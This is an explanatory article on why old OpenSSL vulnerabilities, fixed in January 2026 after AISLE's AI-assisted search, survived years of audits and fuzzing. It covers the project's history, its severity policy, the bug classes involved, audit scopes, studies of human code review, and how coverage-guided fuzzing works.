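# Why old OpenSSL bugs escaped audits and fuzzing until AISLE's AI found them

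## OpenSSL and the security release of January 2026

OpenSSL is an open-source encryption library that web servers, mail programs and operating systems use to set up secure connections and handle the certificates and keys behind them. On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project fixed twelve vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can use to do harm. The security company AISLE had reported all twelve after searching the code with an AI system. Three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000 and had gone undetected through the audits and automated testing that followed Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL bug that let attackers read parts of a server's memory.

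It is uncertain how much of the internet depends on OpenSSL. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days*, written for AISLE, Stanislav Fort (2026) cites unnamed industry estimates of at least two thirds of all traffic. Even if the true share is well below that, a bug in OpenSSL affects a very large number of products at once.

### From SSLeay to OpenSSL

OpenSSL's code is older than the project. It began as SSLeay, a library that Eric Young started writing in 1995, according to Packt's *The history of OpenSSL*. The name combines SSL, then the protocol for secure web connections, with Young's initials. Tim Hudson later joined him, and by 1998 both men worked for C2Net, which sold a secure web server named Stronghold. US export rules at the time allowed American companies to ship only weak cryptography abroad, and Stronghold's selling point was strong encryption that customers anywhere could use.

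Then Young and Hudson decided to leave for RSA, which made a commercial rival, leaving SSLeay's future uncertain. Mark Cox, an Apache web server developer, described what followed in OpenSSL's *Celebrating 20 years of OpenSSL* (2018). He and fellow Apache developer Ralf Engelschall discussed a successor at a conference in October 1998. In December they set up a mailing list and invited Stephen Henson, who knew SSLeay well. Ben Laurie, also from Apache, announced his own plan within days, and the two efforts merged. The founders meant to call the library OpenTLS, but changed the name a few hours before the site went live because far more people knew the acronym SSL than TLS.

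The team built OpenSSL from Young's SSLeay library. On 21 December 1998, Engelschall copied SSLeay 0.8.1b into an empty repository (*Import of old SSLeay release*, 1998), and within nine minutes he had added two later versions, one of them unreleased. The team cleaned up the files, applied some patches and published OpenSSL 0.9.1c on 23 December. The recorded history of the oldest files therefore starts that week, and OpenSSL inherited whatever flaws Young's code had.

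Cox wrote that for its first fifteen years, the project was mostly a small group of people working part time, with members coming and going. Around 2013 it began to expand the group and adopt formal policies, and it now spends most of its sponsors' money on full-time developers. The OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation support the library today. Volunteers and staff lent by companies also contribute.

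The project maintains several release branches. A branch is a line of versions, such as 3.0 or 3.5, that keeps receiving fixes after newer lines have appeared, so that users can stay safe without moving to a new major version. In January 2026, everyone could get fixes for 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, but only customers with a premium support contract could get them for the older 1.1.1 and 1.0.2. (OpenSSL's *NEWS* file dates the next major version, 4.0.0, to 14 April 2026.) The list of branches that contain a bug gives a first idea of its age.

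### How a report becomes a fix and a CVE

Someone who finds a possible vulnerability emails the project privately. A Security Response Team then examines the report. The team consists of people from the Foundation and the Corporation, and volunteer committers, who are developers allowed to change the code.

The team first has to decide whether the bug counts as a vulnerability. OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, as it stood in October 2026, excludes several classes of problem, including attacks that exploit flaws in the processor, bugs that only crash the command-line tool, and misuse of a function that an application should never have exposed to an attacker's data. The project may still fix such a bug, but it will not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. OpenSSL assigns its own CVEs, so each one reflects the maintainers' judgement. Fort emphasises this, saying that the project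 fixes most reported bugs as ordinary changes and that even its lowest rating is harder to reach than outsiders assume.

A bug that qualifies gets one of four severity ratings:

- **Critical** bugs affect common configurations and are likely to be exploitable, for example to steal a server's private key from afar.
- **High** bugs carry a lower risk, perhaps because fewer users run the affected configuration.
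- **Moderate** covers denial of service (crashing a program or overloading it) and flaws in less common protocols.
- **Low** is for bugs that affect only the command-line tool, say, or that need several unlikely conditions at once.

A bug's severity rating determines how quickly and how privately the project handles it. The project keeps Critical and High bugs private and releases new versions of every supported branch to fix them. It aims to keep High bugs private for no more than a month. About two weeks before a release that fixes anything rated above Low, the project sends the details and patches to operating system makers. The public usually learns a week ahead only that a release is coming and how severe the bugs are.

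OpenSSL created this system in response to Heartbleed. It published its first security policy, with only three severity levels, a few months after that bug, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Details Internal Handling of Security Issues*. OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) added the fourth because the maintainers had found that "High" covered too wide a range of problems. High and Critical bugs are uncommon. Before a High bug in the spring of 2020, the last High one was in 2017 and the last Critical one in 2016, according to OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020).

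OpenSSL's ratings often differ from those in vulnerability databases, which mostly use a general scoring system called CVSS. The maintainers reject CVSS because it takes too little account of how likely a given configuration is to be affected. For example, AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* points out that OpenSSL gave the most serious bug of January 2026 a High rating, while the US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. This account uses OpenSSL's ratings.

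OpenSSL changed how it handles Low-severity bugs more than once during 2026. In January the project fixed ten of them in the same release as the serious ones. In March Tomáš Mráz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, announced a Low bug in another *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026) and left the fix for the next release. In June Mráz (2026), in *Address some of the issues with the security policy*, made private handling the default for Low bugs, as it was for Moderate ones. By October the project had reversed this policy, and developers now fix Low bugs in public and list them in a weekly summary.

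### ASN.1 and three kinds of bug

Much of the data OpenSSL reads from files and the network is in ASN.1, the notation and encoding for certificates, keys and signed messages. In its usual binary form, every value has a tag for its type, a length, and contents. For example, the bytes 02 01 05 encode the number 5. The 02 is the tag for an integer, the 01 means that one byte of contents follows, and the 05 is that byte. If the first byte were 04 instead, the bytes would encode a one-byte string. Values can contain other values, and many fields are optional.

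Whoever creates the file chooses all of this, so an attacker can write a false length, leave out a field that is normally there, or put a string where a number belongs. OpenSSL has to check for each of these, and a missing check produces one of three classic bugs.

A **buffer overflow** is a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. For example, if a program reserves a 64-byte buffer for a key but copies in as many bytes as a file specifies, a file that specifies 100 will make it overwrite the 36 bytes after the buffer. If the buffer is on the stack, where the program also stores the address of the instruction to return to, an attacker may be able to redirect the program to their own code. An overflow on the heap, the pool of memory that programs draw on as needed, can be as dangerous, depending on what lies next to the buffer.

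A **NULL pointer dereference** is a read through a pointer that points to nothing, which normally crashes the program. OpenSSL's own sample code had a one-line example until March 1999. The code looked up an attribute of a signature, stored the result in a pointer called `so`, and then tested `so->type`. If the signature had no such attribute, the lookup returned NULL and the test crashed the program. Henson changed the test to `so && (so->type == ...)`, which checks that `so` points to something before reading its type.

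**Type confusion** is treating a stored value as one kind of data when it is another. Where a format allows a value of any kind, OpenSSL keeps it in a structure named ASN1_TYPE, with a tag that identifies the kind and a single slot for the value. The slot can hold a true-or-false value or the memory address of a string. "True" is normally stored as 255, so code that expects a string and doesn't check the tag will treat 255 as an address, try to read memory there, and crash. Checking the tag first prevents this. In OpenSSL's code for PKCS#7, an older format for signed and encrypted messages, one function checks that the tag indicates a string before passing the string on. Another function in the same file did not, which caused the oldest of the twelve bugs.

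### The twelve vulnerabilities

The facts in the table come from the corrected *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, which Mráz (2026) sent to a public security mailing list on the afternoon of the release. The first version, sent 28 minutes earlier, had only ten entries. It omitted CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796, so anyone who worked from it would miss the oldest bug.

PKCS#12 is a file format for a private key with its certificates. CMS, the format that succeeded PKCS#7, is used for example in secure email.

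| CVE | Component | Kind of fault | Severity | Reported | Oldest affected branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7 signature checking | Type confusion | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12 decryption | NULL pointer dereference | Low | 21 Dec 2025 | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering output filter | Buffer overflow (heap) | Low | 1 Dec 2025 | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB encryption mode | Last 1 to 15 bytes left unencrypted and unauthenticated | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | 1.1.1 |
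| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12 "friendly name" | One byte written before the start of a buffer | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | 1.1.1 |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp verification | Type confusion | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | 1.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12 parsing | Type confusion | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | 1.1.1 |
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS message parsing | Buffer overflow (stack) | High | 14 Dec 2025 | 3.0 |
| CVE-2025-15468 | QUIC, a newer transport protocol | NULL pointer dereference | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | 3.3 |
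| CVE-2025-66199 | Certificate compression in TLS 1.3 | Excessive memory use | Low | 8 Nov 2025 | 3.3 |
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12 integrity check | Buffer overflow (stack), invalid or NULL pointer | Moderate | 11 Sep 2025 | 3.4 |
| CVE-2025-15469 | `openssl dgst` command | Input over 16 MB silently cut off | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | 3.5 |

The last column gives the oldest branch still supported. The maintainers did not analyse 3.1 or 3.2, which were no longer supported, but the QUIC bug first appeared in 3.2.

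Seven of the twelve bugs are in code that handles ASN.1 files and messages, and four of those seven concern PKCS#12 alone. A PKCS#12 file normally contains the user's own private key, so people rarely open one from a stranger, which is why the ratings are so mild. Mráz gave this reason for rating CVE-2025-11187 only Moderate, although the attacker controls the length of the overflow. He named running an attacker's code as a possible result only for that bug and the one rated High. Most of the rest can at worst crash a program or slow it down. Two of the exceptions, the OCB bug and the cut-off input bug, involve no memory error but leave part of a message without the protection the user asked for.

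AISLE filed ten of its twelve reports between 1 December and 8 January. It had reported the Moderate bug in September, 33 days before Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. The High bug went from report to release in 44 days, somewhat longer than the policy's goal of a month. AISLE staff wrote or co-wrote the fixes for five of the twelve bugs. In its own post, AISLE gives the same number for fixes that its analyser recommended and OpenSSL adopted.

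### How old the bugs were

Press coverage of the release emphasized the bugs' age. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) described some as "dating back to 1998", and AISLE used nearly the same phrase. Fort wrote that three of the twelve bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, but he named only one of them, CVE-2026-22796, which he said came from SSLeay.

According to the advisory, three of the twelve bugs go back to version 1.0.2, four go back only to 1.1.1, and five exist only in the 3.x branches. At most three can therefore be "decades old." The advisory covers no versions earlier than 1.0.2, which was first released in January 2015, so confirming that these are Fort's three requires checking the history of the files.

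The OpenSSL commit history for the file affected by CVE-2026-22796 begins with Engelschall's imports of 21 December 1998, so the file came from SSLeay. Henson shortened the faulty function in a May 1999 change (OpenSSL, 1999), and both the old and new versions return the value as a string without checking its tag. This proves that the fault existed by May 1999. The claim that it was already in Young's code rests on Fort's statement, which the file's origin makes easy to believe.

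CVE-2025-69421 is a little younger. According to the OpenSSL history, Henson added its file on 28 March 1999 while he was building PKCS#12 support into the library. Apple's archive has a copy from OpenSSL 0.9.6, released in 2000, in which the function already reads the encrypted data through a pointer without checking whether the pointer is NULL. The function was later given a longer name, but it still lacked the check when the bug was found.

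The file containing the CVE-2025-68160 bug dates from 20 September 2000 (OpenSSL, 2000). Richard Levitte wrote it for VMS, an operating system on which each write to a file could become a separate record. His filter collected text until a line was complete, then wrote the whole line at once. The new file opened with the name and copyright notice of an older buffering filter by Young, so Levitte probably started from a copy. A release was close, so he limited the filter to VMS to avoid breaking anything elsewhere. The project didn't include the filter in every OpenSSL build until March 2016, and even then only VMS used it. The bug was 25 years old when AISLE reported it, but for the first 15 of those years few people outside VMS would have had the code on their machines.

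So the dates fit: 1998 or early 1999, 1999, and 2000. The three bugs that go back to version 1.0.2 are the ones Fort meant.

All three are rated Low, which some accounts of the release miss. The High bug, CVE-2025-15467, might let a stranger take over a mail server, but it is much newer. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* page lists it as starting with version 3.0.0, released in September 2021, and Mráz lists 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 as unaffected. A third-party summary with the same title as AISLE's post, *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities*, wrongly dates this bug to 1998, which would mean the more dangerous flaw had been there for 27 years.

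The High-severity bug was about four years old when AISLE reported it. The Moderate-severity bug, introduced in version 3.4, had been in released versions for less than a year. Auditors who reviewed OpenSSL in the first years after Heartbleed could not have caught either bug, because the faulty code did not exist yet.

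## Human review of OpenSSL after Heartbleed

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a missing length check in OpenSSL's code for TLS, the protocol that replaced SSL for secure connections. TLS has an optional feature that lets either side send a "heartbeat" message to check whether the other is still there. The receiver must send the message's contents back. The message begins with one byte for its type and two bytes that state the length of the contents. The contents follow, and then at least 16 bytes of random padding.

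OpenSSL used the stated length without comparing it with the size of the message that had arrived. Hanus (2014), in *Warum sind Programmiersprachen wichtig?*, a talk on why programming languages matter, reprinted the faulty lines. They worked as follows:

1. OpenSSL read the stated length into a variable named `payload`.
2. It set aside a reply buffer of `1 + 2 + payload + padding` bytes.
3. It copied `payload` bytes into the reply, starting at the first byte of the contents.
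4. It added padding and sent the reply.

An attacker can send a single byte of contents but state a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The reply buffer is big enough, so nothing overflows. But OpenSSL copies past the one real byte into whatever comes next in memory, which may include passwords, other users' data or the server's private key, and sends all of it to the attacker. The attacker can repeat this as often as they like. A malicious server could do the same to a client.

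The repair was short. *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* (Ericson, 2026) shows its central test, `1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length`. OpenSSL now ignores a message if the header, stated contents and minimum padding add up to more than the number of bytes received.

The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL's repository on 31 December 2011 and reached users with version 1.0.1 in March 2012. The project announced it on 7 April 2014, about two years later. Two groups had found it independently. Neel Mehta of Google's security team, who reported it first, found it by reading OpenSSL's SSL code line by line, after many other readers had missed it. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it while improving their commercial tool for testing network protocols.

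### Staffing and review before and after

*OpenSSL after HeartBleed* (Hudson and Salz, 2016), by two members of the OpenSSL team, lists the people who missed the Heartbleed bug. An outside contributor wrote the code, and the team member who reviewed it before accepting it overlooked the error. The other team members either didn't review the code or overlooked the error too. Several outside auditors, the security teams of large companies that used OpenSSL, and the developers who built on it also missed the bug. None of the code analysis tools then in use reported it.

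Hudson and Salz concluded from this that a code review requires the reviewer to read the code in detail, and that it is a mistake to assume users will review open source code simply because they can.

OpenSSL had few people to read its code. Hudson and Salz, who gave the talk *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*, counted two main developers before Heartbleed, while David Wheeler, in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, counted only one person working on the project full time. Donations came to less than $2,000 a year. According to Linux.com's account of the talk, Salz said the two developers barely made enough to live on. Their income came from consulting, mostly on FIPS 140, a standard that cryptographic products must meet before the US government will buy them. That work took time away from handling bugs and other people's patches. Money wasn't the only constraint, since Wheeler notes that the project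 had some income and had even turned money away.

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen companies to fund important but neglected open source projects through a new Core Infrastructure Initiative. By December 2014, OpenSSL had fifteen team members. Four were paid to work on it full time, two by the Initiative and two from donations. The team also began requiring a team member to review each change. This was a large improvement on 2013, but OpenSSL was still a small project. The Register's *OpenSSL fixes bug, gets dissed by German gov* (early 2016) put the team at around a dozen developers, most of them volunteers.

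Compulsory review applies only to new changes, so it does not cover code committed in 1999 that nobody has had a reason to change since. To find bugs there, the project depended on people going back to read old files, and the main organized attempts to do so were the outside audits.

### What the outside auditors examined

In an audit, outside specialists are commissioned to examine code, with an agreed scope and number of days. In a post for AISLE, Fort wrote that teams including Google's had audited OpenSSL extensively for over two decades, but he didn't name any audits. At least four outside teams have published reviews of OpenSSL since Heartbleed, and a fifth has reviewed new features written for it.

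Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned one of the earliest reviews of OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Meyer zu Bergsten, Korthaus and colleagues (2015), in *Quellcode-basierte Untersuchung von kryptographisch relevanten Aspekten der OpenSSL-Bibliothek*, studied version 1.0.1g, the release that fixed the bug. They counted about 272,000 lines of C, excluding comments and blank lines, and marked each directory as relevant to their study or not. They were mainly interested in TLS 1.2, so they kept the TLS code and much of what it relies on, including the main cipher, certificates and ASN.1.

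In a separate vulnerability analysis, Meyer zu Bergsten and colleagues reviewed known attacks on TLS and examined how OpenSSL generates keys and checks certificates. The Register reported criticism of the random number generator and compiler settings. The German team also noted that OpenSSL's test suite had no tests written from an attacker's point of view.

The best-known audit also took place in 2015. The Core Infrastructure Initiative commissioned it, the Open Crypto Audit Project organized it, and the security company NCC Group did the work. In its announcement, NCC Group (2015) said it might be the largest review of OpenSSL so far, but warned that it would not cover all of the code. According to OpenSSL (2016), the auditors first concentrated on libcrypto, the half of the library that contains the ciphers and file formats, and turned to TLS in a second phase. They worked on version 1.1.0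 before its release because the developers had rewritten much of the TLS code and wanted it checked.

According to *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit* (White, 2016), the organizers gave high priority to TLS, certificates and ASN.1, and low priority to S/MIME, the secure email standard built on PKCS#7 and CMS. The auditors checked ASN.1 mainly with tools, including fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They fuzzed two certificate-reading functions for 228 hours each, and neither crashed in a total of 57 million runs.

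The second phase produced more serious results. White listed two possible buffer overflows that might let an attacker run code and two flaws that might allow denial of service. But OpenSSL reported that the audit had revealed no defect of Moderate severity or above in any released version. Both accounts can be true because a bug that exists only in unreleased code can't harm users and doesn't get a CVE.

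The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits for open source projects, organized two later reviews. For version 1.1.1, it hired the French company Quarkslab. According to Quarkslab's *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2019), two engineers spent a total of 60 working days on four components: the new TLS 1.3 protocol, the random number generator, the password login protocol SRP, and a bridge to Microsoft's cryptography software. They found two ways to crash a client, and OpenSSL fixed both before it released 1.1.1. They also recommended that the developers check pointers more often.

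The Quarkslab engineers also studied past vulnerabilities, but only those found after 2014. They assumed that code more than five years old "widely differs from the current one". This was reasonable for the TLS code, which the OpenSSL team had largely rewritten, but wrong for the files containing the three oldest bugs of January 2026, which had been there since about 2000.

For OSTIF's next review, four consultants from the company Trail of Bits examined version 3.1.2 in August and September 2023. *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (Ammann, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2024) puts the effort at nine engineer-weeks, spent mainly on "providers", a system introduced in version 3.0 that lets users swap in different implementations of the ciphers. The consultants reported 23 findings, which they rated on their own scale as four Medium, six Low and thirteen Informational, with none High. OpenSSL (2024) counted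 24 findings and decided that none deserved a CVE. Alpha-Omega, which funds open source security, paid for the work, and the OpenSSL Foundation (2024) highlighted it in its first annual report.

Several Trail of Bits findings resemble the bugs that AISLE later reported. For example, ten functions could crash because they didn't check whether a pointer to the chosen cipher was NULL. Another function freed memory but kept the old pointers to it, although the equivalent function for a different algorithm cleared them. The consultants also checked OpenSSL's web client for a fault recently found in curl, a widely used download tool, and found a similar one. So professional auditors can spot missing checks in OpenSSL when they look at the right code.

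The remaining auditor, 7ASecurity, reviewed features that the DEfO project had written for OpenSSL. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2023) covers HPKE, a method of public-key encryption. A later *Pentest Report* covers Encrypted ClientHello, which hides details of a new connection from eavesdroppers. The auditors spent 35 working days on the second review in November and December 2025. AISLE was reporting faults in much older parts of the library at about the same time.

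### Whether the old code was in scope

The table shows how the four general audits treated the components that matter most here. The line-buffering filter belongs to BIO, OpenSSL's layer for reading and writing data.

| Component | BSI study, 2015 | NCC Group, 2015 | Quarkslab, 2018–19 | Trail of Bits, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKCS#7 | Marked not relevant | Low priority, as part of S/MIME | Outside scope | Not on the list of reviewed code |
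| PKCS#12 | Marked not relevant | Not among the stated goals | Outside scope | Not on the list; its key derivation expressly left out |
| CMS | Marked not relevant | Low priority, as part of S/MIME | Outside scope | Not on the list |
| Timestamping | Marked not relevant | Not among the stated goals | Outside scope | Not on the list |
| Line-buffering filter | BIO marked not relevant | BIO in scope, with a focus on other functions | Outside scope | Not on the list |

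None of the four teams set out to read the code behind the three oldest bugs. NCC Group came closest, because its review included BIO, the part of OpenSSL that contains the line-buffering filter. But White said the BIO work focused on how filters combine and on file functions. He listed the systems in scope as Linux, the BSDs, Windows, OS X and several commercial versions of Unix. In 2015 OpenSSL still compiled the line-buffering filter only for VMS, which he didn't list.

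The same pattern holds for some of the newer bugs. Eight of the twelve vulnerabilities were already in the version that Trail of Bits examined. One was the fault in OCB, a mode that uses a cipher such as AES to encrypt and authenticate a message. Ammann and colleagues listed the AES modes they had reviewed, which did not include OCB, and stated that they had not reviewed the others.

It made sense for an auditor with a few weeks to start with TLS, because anyone on the internet can send a TLS message to a web server, whereas a PKCS#12 file usually comes from its owner. But each client and auditor made much the same choice, so the later audits did little to fill the gaps the earlier ones left.

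The reviewers had to choose what to read because they didn't have time to read all of the code. A common recommendation for careful code inspection is about 200 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need roughly 1,360 hours, or 34 working weeks, to read the C code that the German team counted. In their nine engineer-weeks, the Trail of Bits consultants could have read at most about 72,000 lines, or roughly a quarter of the 2014 code. They also had to write fuzzers, run analysis tools and document their findings, and the library had changed a great deal since then. Ammann and colleagues called it unrealistic to audit even the whole of EVP, OpenSSL's general interface to its ciphers, by hand.

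"Heavily audited" is therefore a fair description of OpenSSL's TLS code. It is misleading for PKCS#7 and PKCS#12.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Audit reports show what auditors found, but nobody knows how much they missed. Researchers can measure this by giving people code with known flaws.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 freelance developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the average was a little over two. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their higher counts may partly reflect a greater willingness to report anything suspicious.

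In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and her colleagues asked 146 people to review code that failed to check its input properly, the same broad type of mistake as trusting the length in a heartbeat message. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. Reviewers did better when the code made a possible attack visible. Many who missed the flaw found it once the researchers warned them that there was one, but 60 participants (41%) still couldn't find it.

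In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and other colleagues had 150 developers review a code change and told some of them to pay attention to security. This instruction made those developers about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

These results don't give a detection rate for OpenSSL, because the participants were not specialists in cryptographic code and worked for a limited time on short pieces of unfamiliar software. A professional auditor should do better, though a tangled C function from 1999 is harder to read than a small web application. The effect of instructions is probably the most useful finding. A developer who opens a file to rename a function is much less likely to notice a security flaw than one who is looking for flaws.

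*Toward effective secure code reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers raised many kinds of security concern, but they discussed memory errors less often than the projects' past vulnerabilities seemed to warrant. Developers tried to address around 40% of the concerns, only acknowledged about a third, and left nearly a fifth unfixed because they disagreed about the solution.

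### How long vulnerabilities survive

Old code still contains flaws, as we would expect if reviewers miss many of them. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over the years, which suggests that fewer remained. But they were found slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

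Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured lifetimes on a larger scale in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They used the history of the lines changed by each fix to estimate when developers introduced the vulnerability. This method is unreliable for a single bug but works reasonably well for the average of a large group. The average lifetime was around four years across the projects, about two for the browser Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL.

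They also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which a vulnerability is equally likely to be found in each year it survives. With an average lifetime of seven years, just under 3% of vulnerabilities (e^(−25/7)) would last at least 25 years. Three of the twelve disclosed in January 2026 had lasted that long.

Twelve bugs are a small sample, and OpenSSL was too young at the time of the study to have any 25-year-old vulnerabilities, but the difference is still large. It would make sense if AISLE had searched parts of the library where people had seldom looked, because bugs there would have been less likely to be found each year than bugs elsewhere. Also, lifetime studies can count only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found, so the true average lifetime must be longer than the measured one.

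### Why nobody reported the old bugs

The oldest bugs may have survived because nobody had the job of reading that code, because people read it and missed the faults, or because they noticed the faults and thought them harmless.

The audit scopes are strong evidence that nobody was responsible for reviewing OpenSSL's PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 code. Four teams could have examined it, but all four spent their time on something else. Auditors also gave much attention to whether OpenSSL implements its cryptography correctly, but many vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries are unrelated to that. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) collected the published vulnerabilities of eight such libraries and found that 37% were memory errors and 27% were cryptographic mistakes.

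However, audit scopes don't show what people read outside contracted audits. Independent researchers, Linux distributors and the developers of OpenSSL's forks could read any of the code. Most left no record of what they read, and people who read a file and find nothing rarely publish that.

Developers certainly opened the three files, because they shortened one of the faulty functions, renamed another and later added the line-buffering filter to every build. Each change put a developer close to a fault, but the developer didn't fix it. However, none of this work was a security review, and the experiment with instructions suggests that this matters a lot.

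The evidence that readers missed faults is better for other parts of OpenSSL. One example is Heartbleed, which a team member missed when reviewing the code to decide whether to accept it. Another is CVE-2016-2105, a buffer overflow in a function that encodes data as text. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 1.0.1* credits the independent researcher Guido Vranken with finding it, and the affected versions include the one that Meyer zu Bergsten and colleagues studied. The function is part of EVP, which they had marked as relevant and chosen to examine. They may not have read every line of EVP, but the overflow was still there when they finished.

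The function behind the High-severity bug of January 2026 is in `evp_lib.c`, where Trail of Bits also found the ten functions with missing NULL checks. Some of those ten read a cipher's settings from ASN.1 data, as the faulty function does. A fuzzer had led the consultants to the file, and they were mainly interested in how EVP worked with providers. They worked on neighbouring functions in September 2023 but didn't report the overflow. It is unknown whether any of them read the faulty function itself.

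The idea that someone saw the old bugs and thought they were harmless has the least support, though it isn't absurd. According to OpenSSL's account of the NCC Group audit, many reported "vulnerabilities" got no CVE because attackers couldn't exploit them in practice, or because only a mistake in the calling program could trigger them. White mentioned potential bugs that the auditors dismissed after realizing that other code handled the bad input. Trail of Bits gave the ten missing NULL checks it found its lowest rating, and 7ASecurity did the same with a possible NULL dereference in the HPKE code. Someone who noticed a similar crash in PKCS#12 in 2010 might well have dismissed it too.

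Maintainers and outsiders still disagree about such cases. In July 2026, for example, OpenSSL's maintainers had to explain in *On the "HollowByte" denial-of-service report* (2026) how they had handled a report from the security company Okta. Okta had found that older versions of OpenSSL enlarged a memory buffer after reading only the four-byte header of a message. The maintainers agreed that the behaviour was real and changed the code, but objected to how Okta's report had presented it.

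But in all these cases, the people who noticed a problem recorded it. More than half of the Trail of Bits findings were rated Informational, yet the consultants described each one and recommended a fix. OpenSSL's developers also fixed such faults when they saw them, as Henson did in 1999 with the missing NULL check in the sample code. There is no known earlier report of the three oldest bugs. When AISLE reported them, the maintainers accepted all three as low-severity vulnerabilities.

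The remaining explanations are that too few people read the code and that those who did missed the faults. How much each explains depends on how hard the faults were to see. If each reader of the PKCS#7 function independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing the missing check, about the average in Edmundson's experiment, ten readers would all miss it less than 2% of the time. If the chance is one in twenty, they would all miss it 60% of the time. A bug that survived for more than 26 years could therefore have had dozens of attentive readers if it was hard to see, but must have had very few if it was easy.

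## What fuzzing reached and what it could not reach

Fuzzing gets around the main limit on human reviewers, their time, because a fuzzer can often try more than a thousand inputs a second. Ben Laurie, one of OpenSSL's founders, added the project's first fuzzing code in a 2016 commit titled "Add fuzzing!" OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open source projects, runs OpenSSL's fuzzing code continuously.

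In his post for AISLE, Fort wrote that OpenSSL had been fuzzed for "millions of CPU-hours" (one CPU-hour is one processor working for one hour) before his company found the January bugs. A fuzzer tests only the functions that somebody has connected it to, and until 2026 OpenSSL had no dedicated fuzzing code for PKCS#12 files, where four of the twelve bugs were. The CPU-hours figure may therefore make the bugs sound harder to find than they were.

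### How a fuzzer searches

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces fuzzing to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues. The simplest fuzzers generate random inputs without using the results of earlier ones. The two that OpenSSL supports, libFuzzer and AFL, are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the code each input reaches and use this to generate new inputs.

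A library such as OpenSSL has no single starting point for a fuzzer to run, so a developer has to write a fuzz target, often called a harness. This short function receives a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to chosen library functions. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), the harness has to turn the bytes into suitable arguments, call the functions in a sensible order, handle errors without crashing and free all the memory it used.

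The fuzzer then works in a loop:

1. The developer supplies some seed inputs, such as a few valid certificates. These form the starting corpus, the fuzzer's collection of useful inputs.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, deleting bytes or inserting a piece of another input.
3. It runs the target on the mutated input and records which branches of the code were executed.
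4. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Both libFuzzer and AFL also take some account of how often a branch ran.
5. If the program failed, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can reproduce the failure.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 2.

Step 4 greatly reduces the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. A random guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that passes the first check, mutates it until it passes the second, and so on. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so the fuzzer needs around a thousand in total, plus the mutations it wastes on the rest of the file.

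This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a partly correct guess then reaches no new code. Checksums and signatures are a larger obstacle of the same kind, because almost any mutation makes them wrong and the program rejects the input before reaching the code behind the check. *Orion* (2025) notes that developers often have to provide carefully made seeds, or put the expected values into the target, to get past complicated checks.

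The fuzzer also has to detect failures. A NULL pointer dereference normally crashes the program, but a write one byte past the end of a buffer may have no visible effect. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The libFuzzer instructions in OpenSSL's fuzzing directory enable AddressSanitizer, which catches reads and writes outside a buffer, and a second sanitizer for operations that C leaves undefined.

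A sanitizer doesn't check whether a result is correct. If a function encrypts a message wrongly without misusing memory, the fuzzer will treat the run as a success. A target can catch such mistakes if it computes the result in two ways and stops when they differ. Fuzzing sometimes finds these errors. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found one in OpenSSL's arithmetic, where a carry from one digit to the next went wrong.

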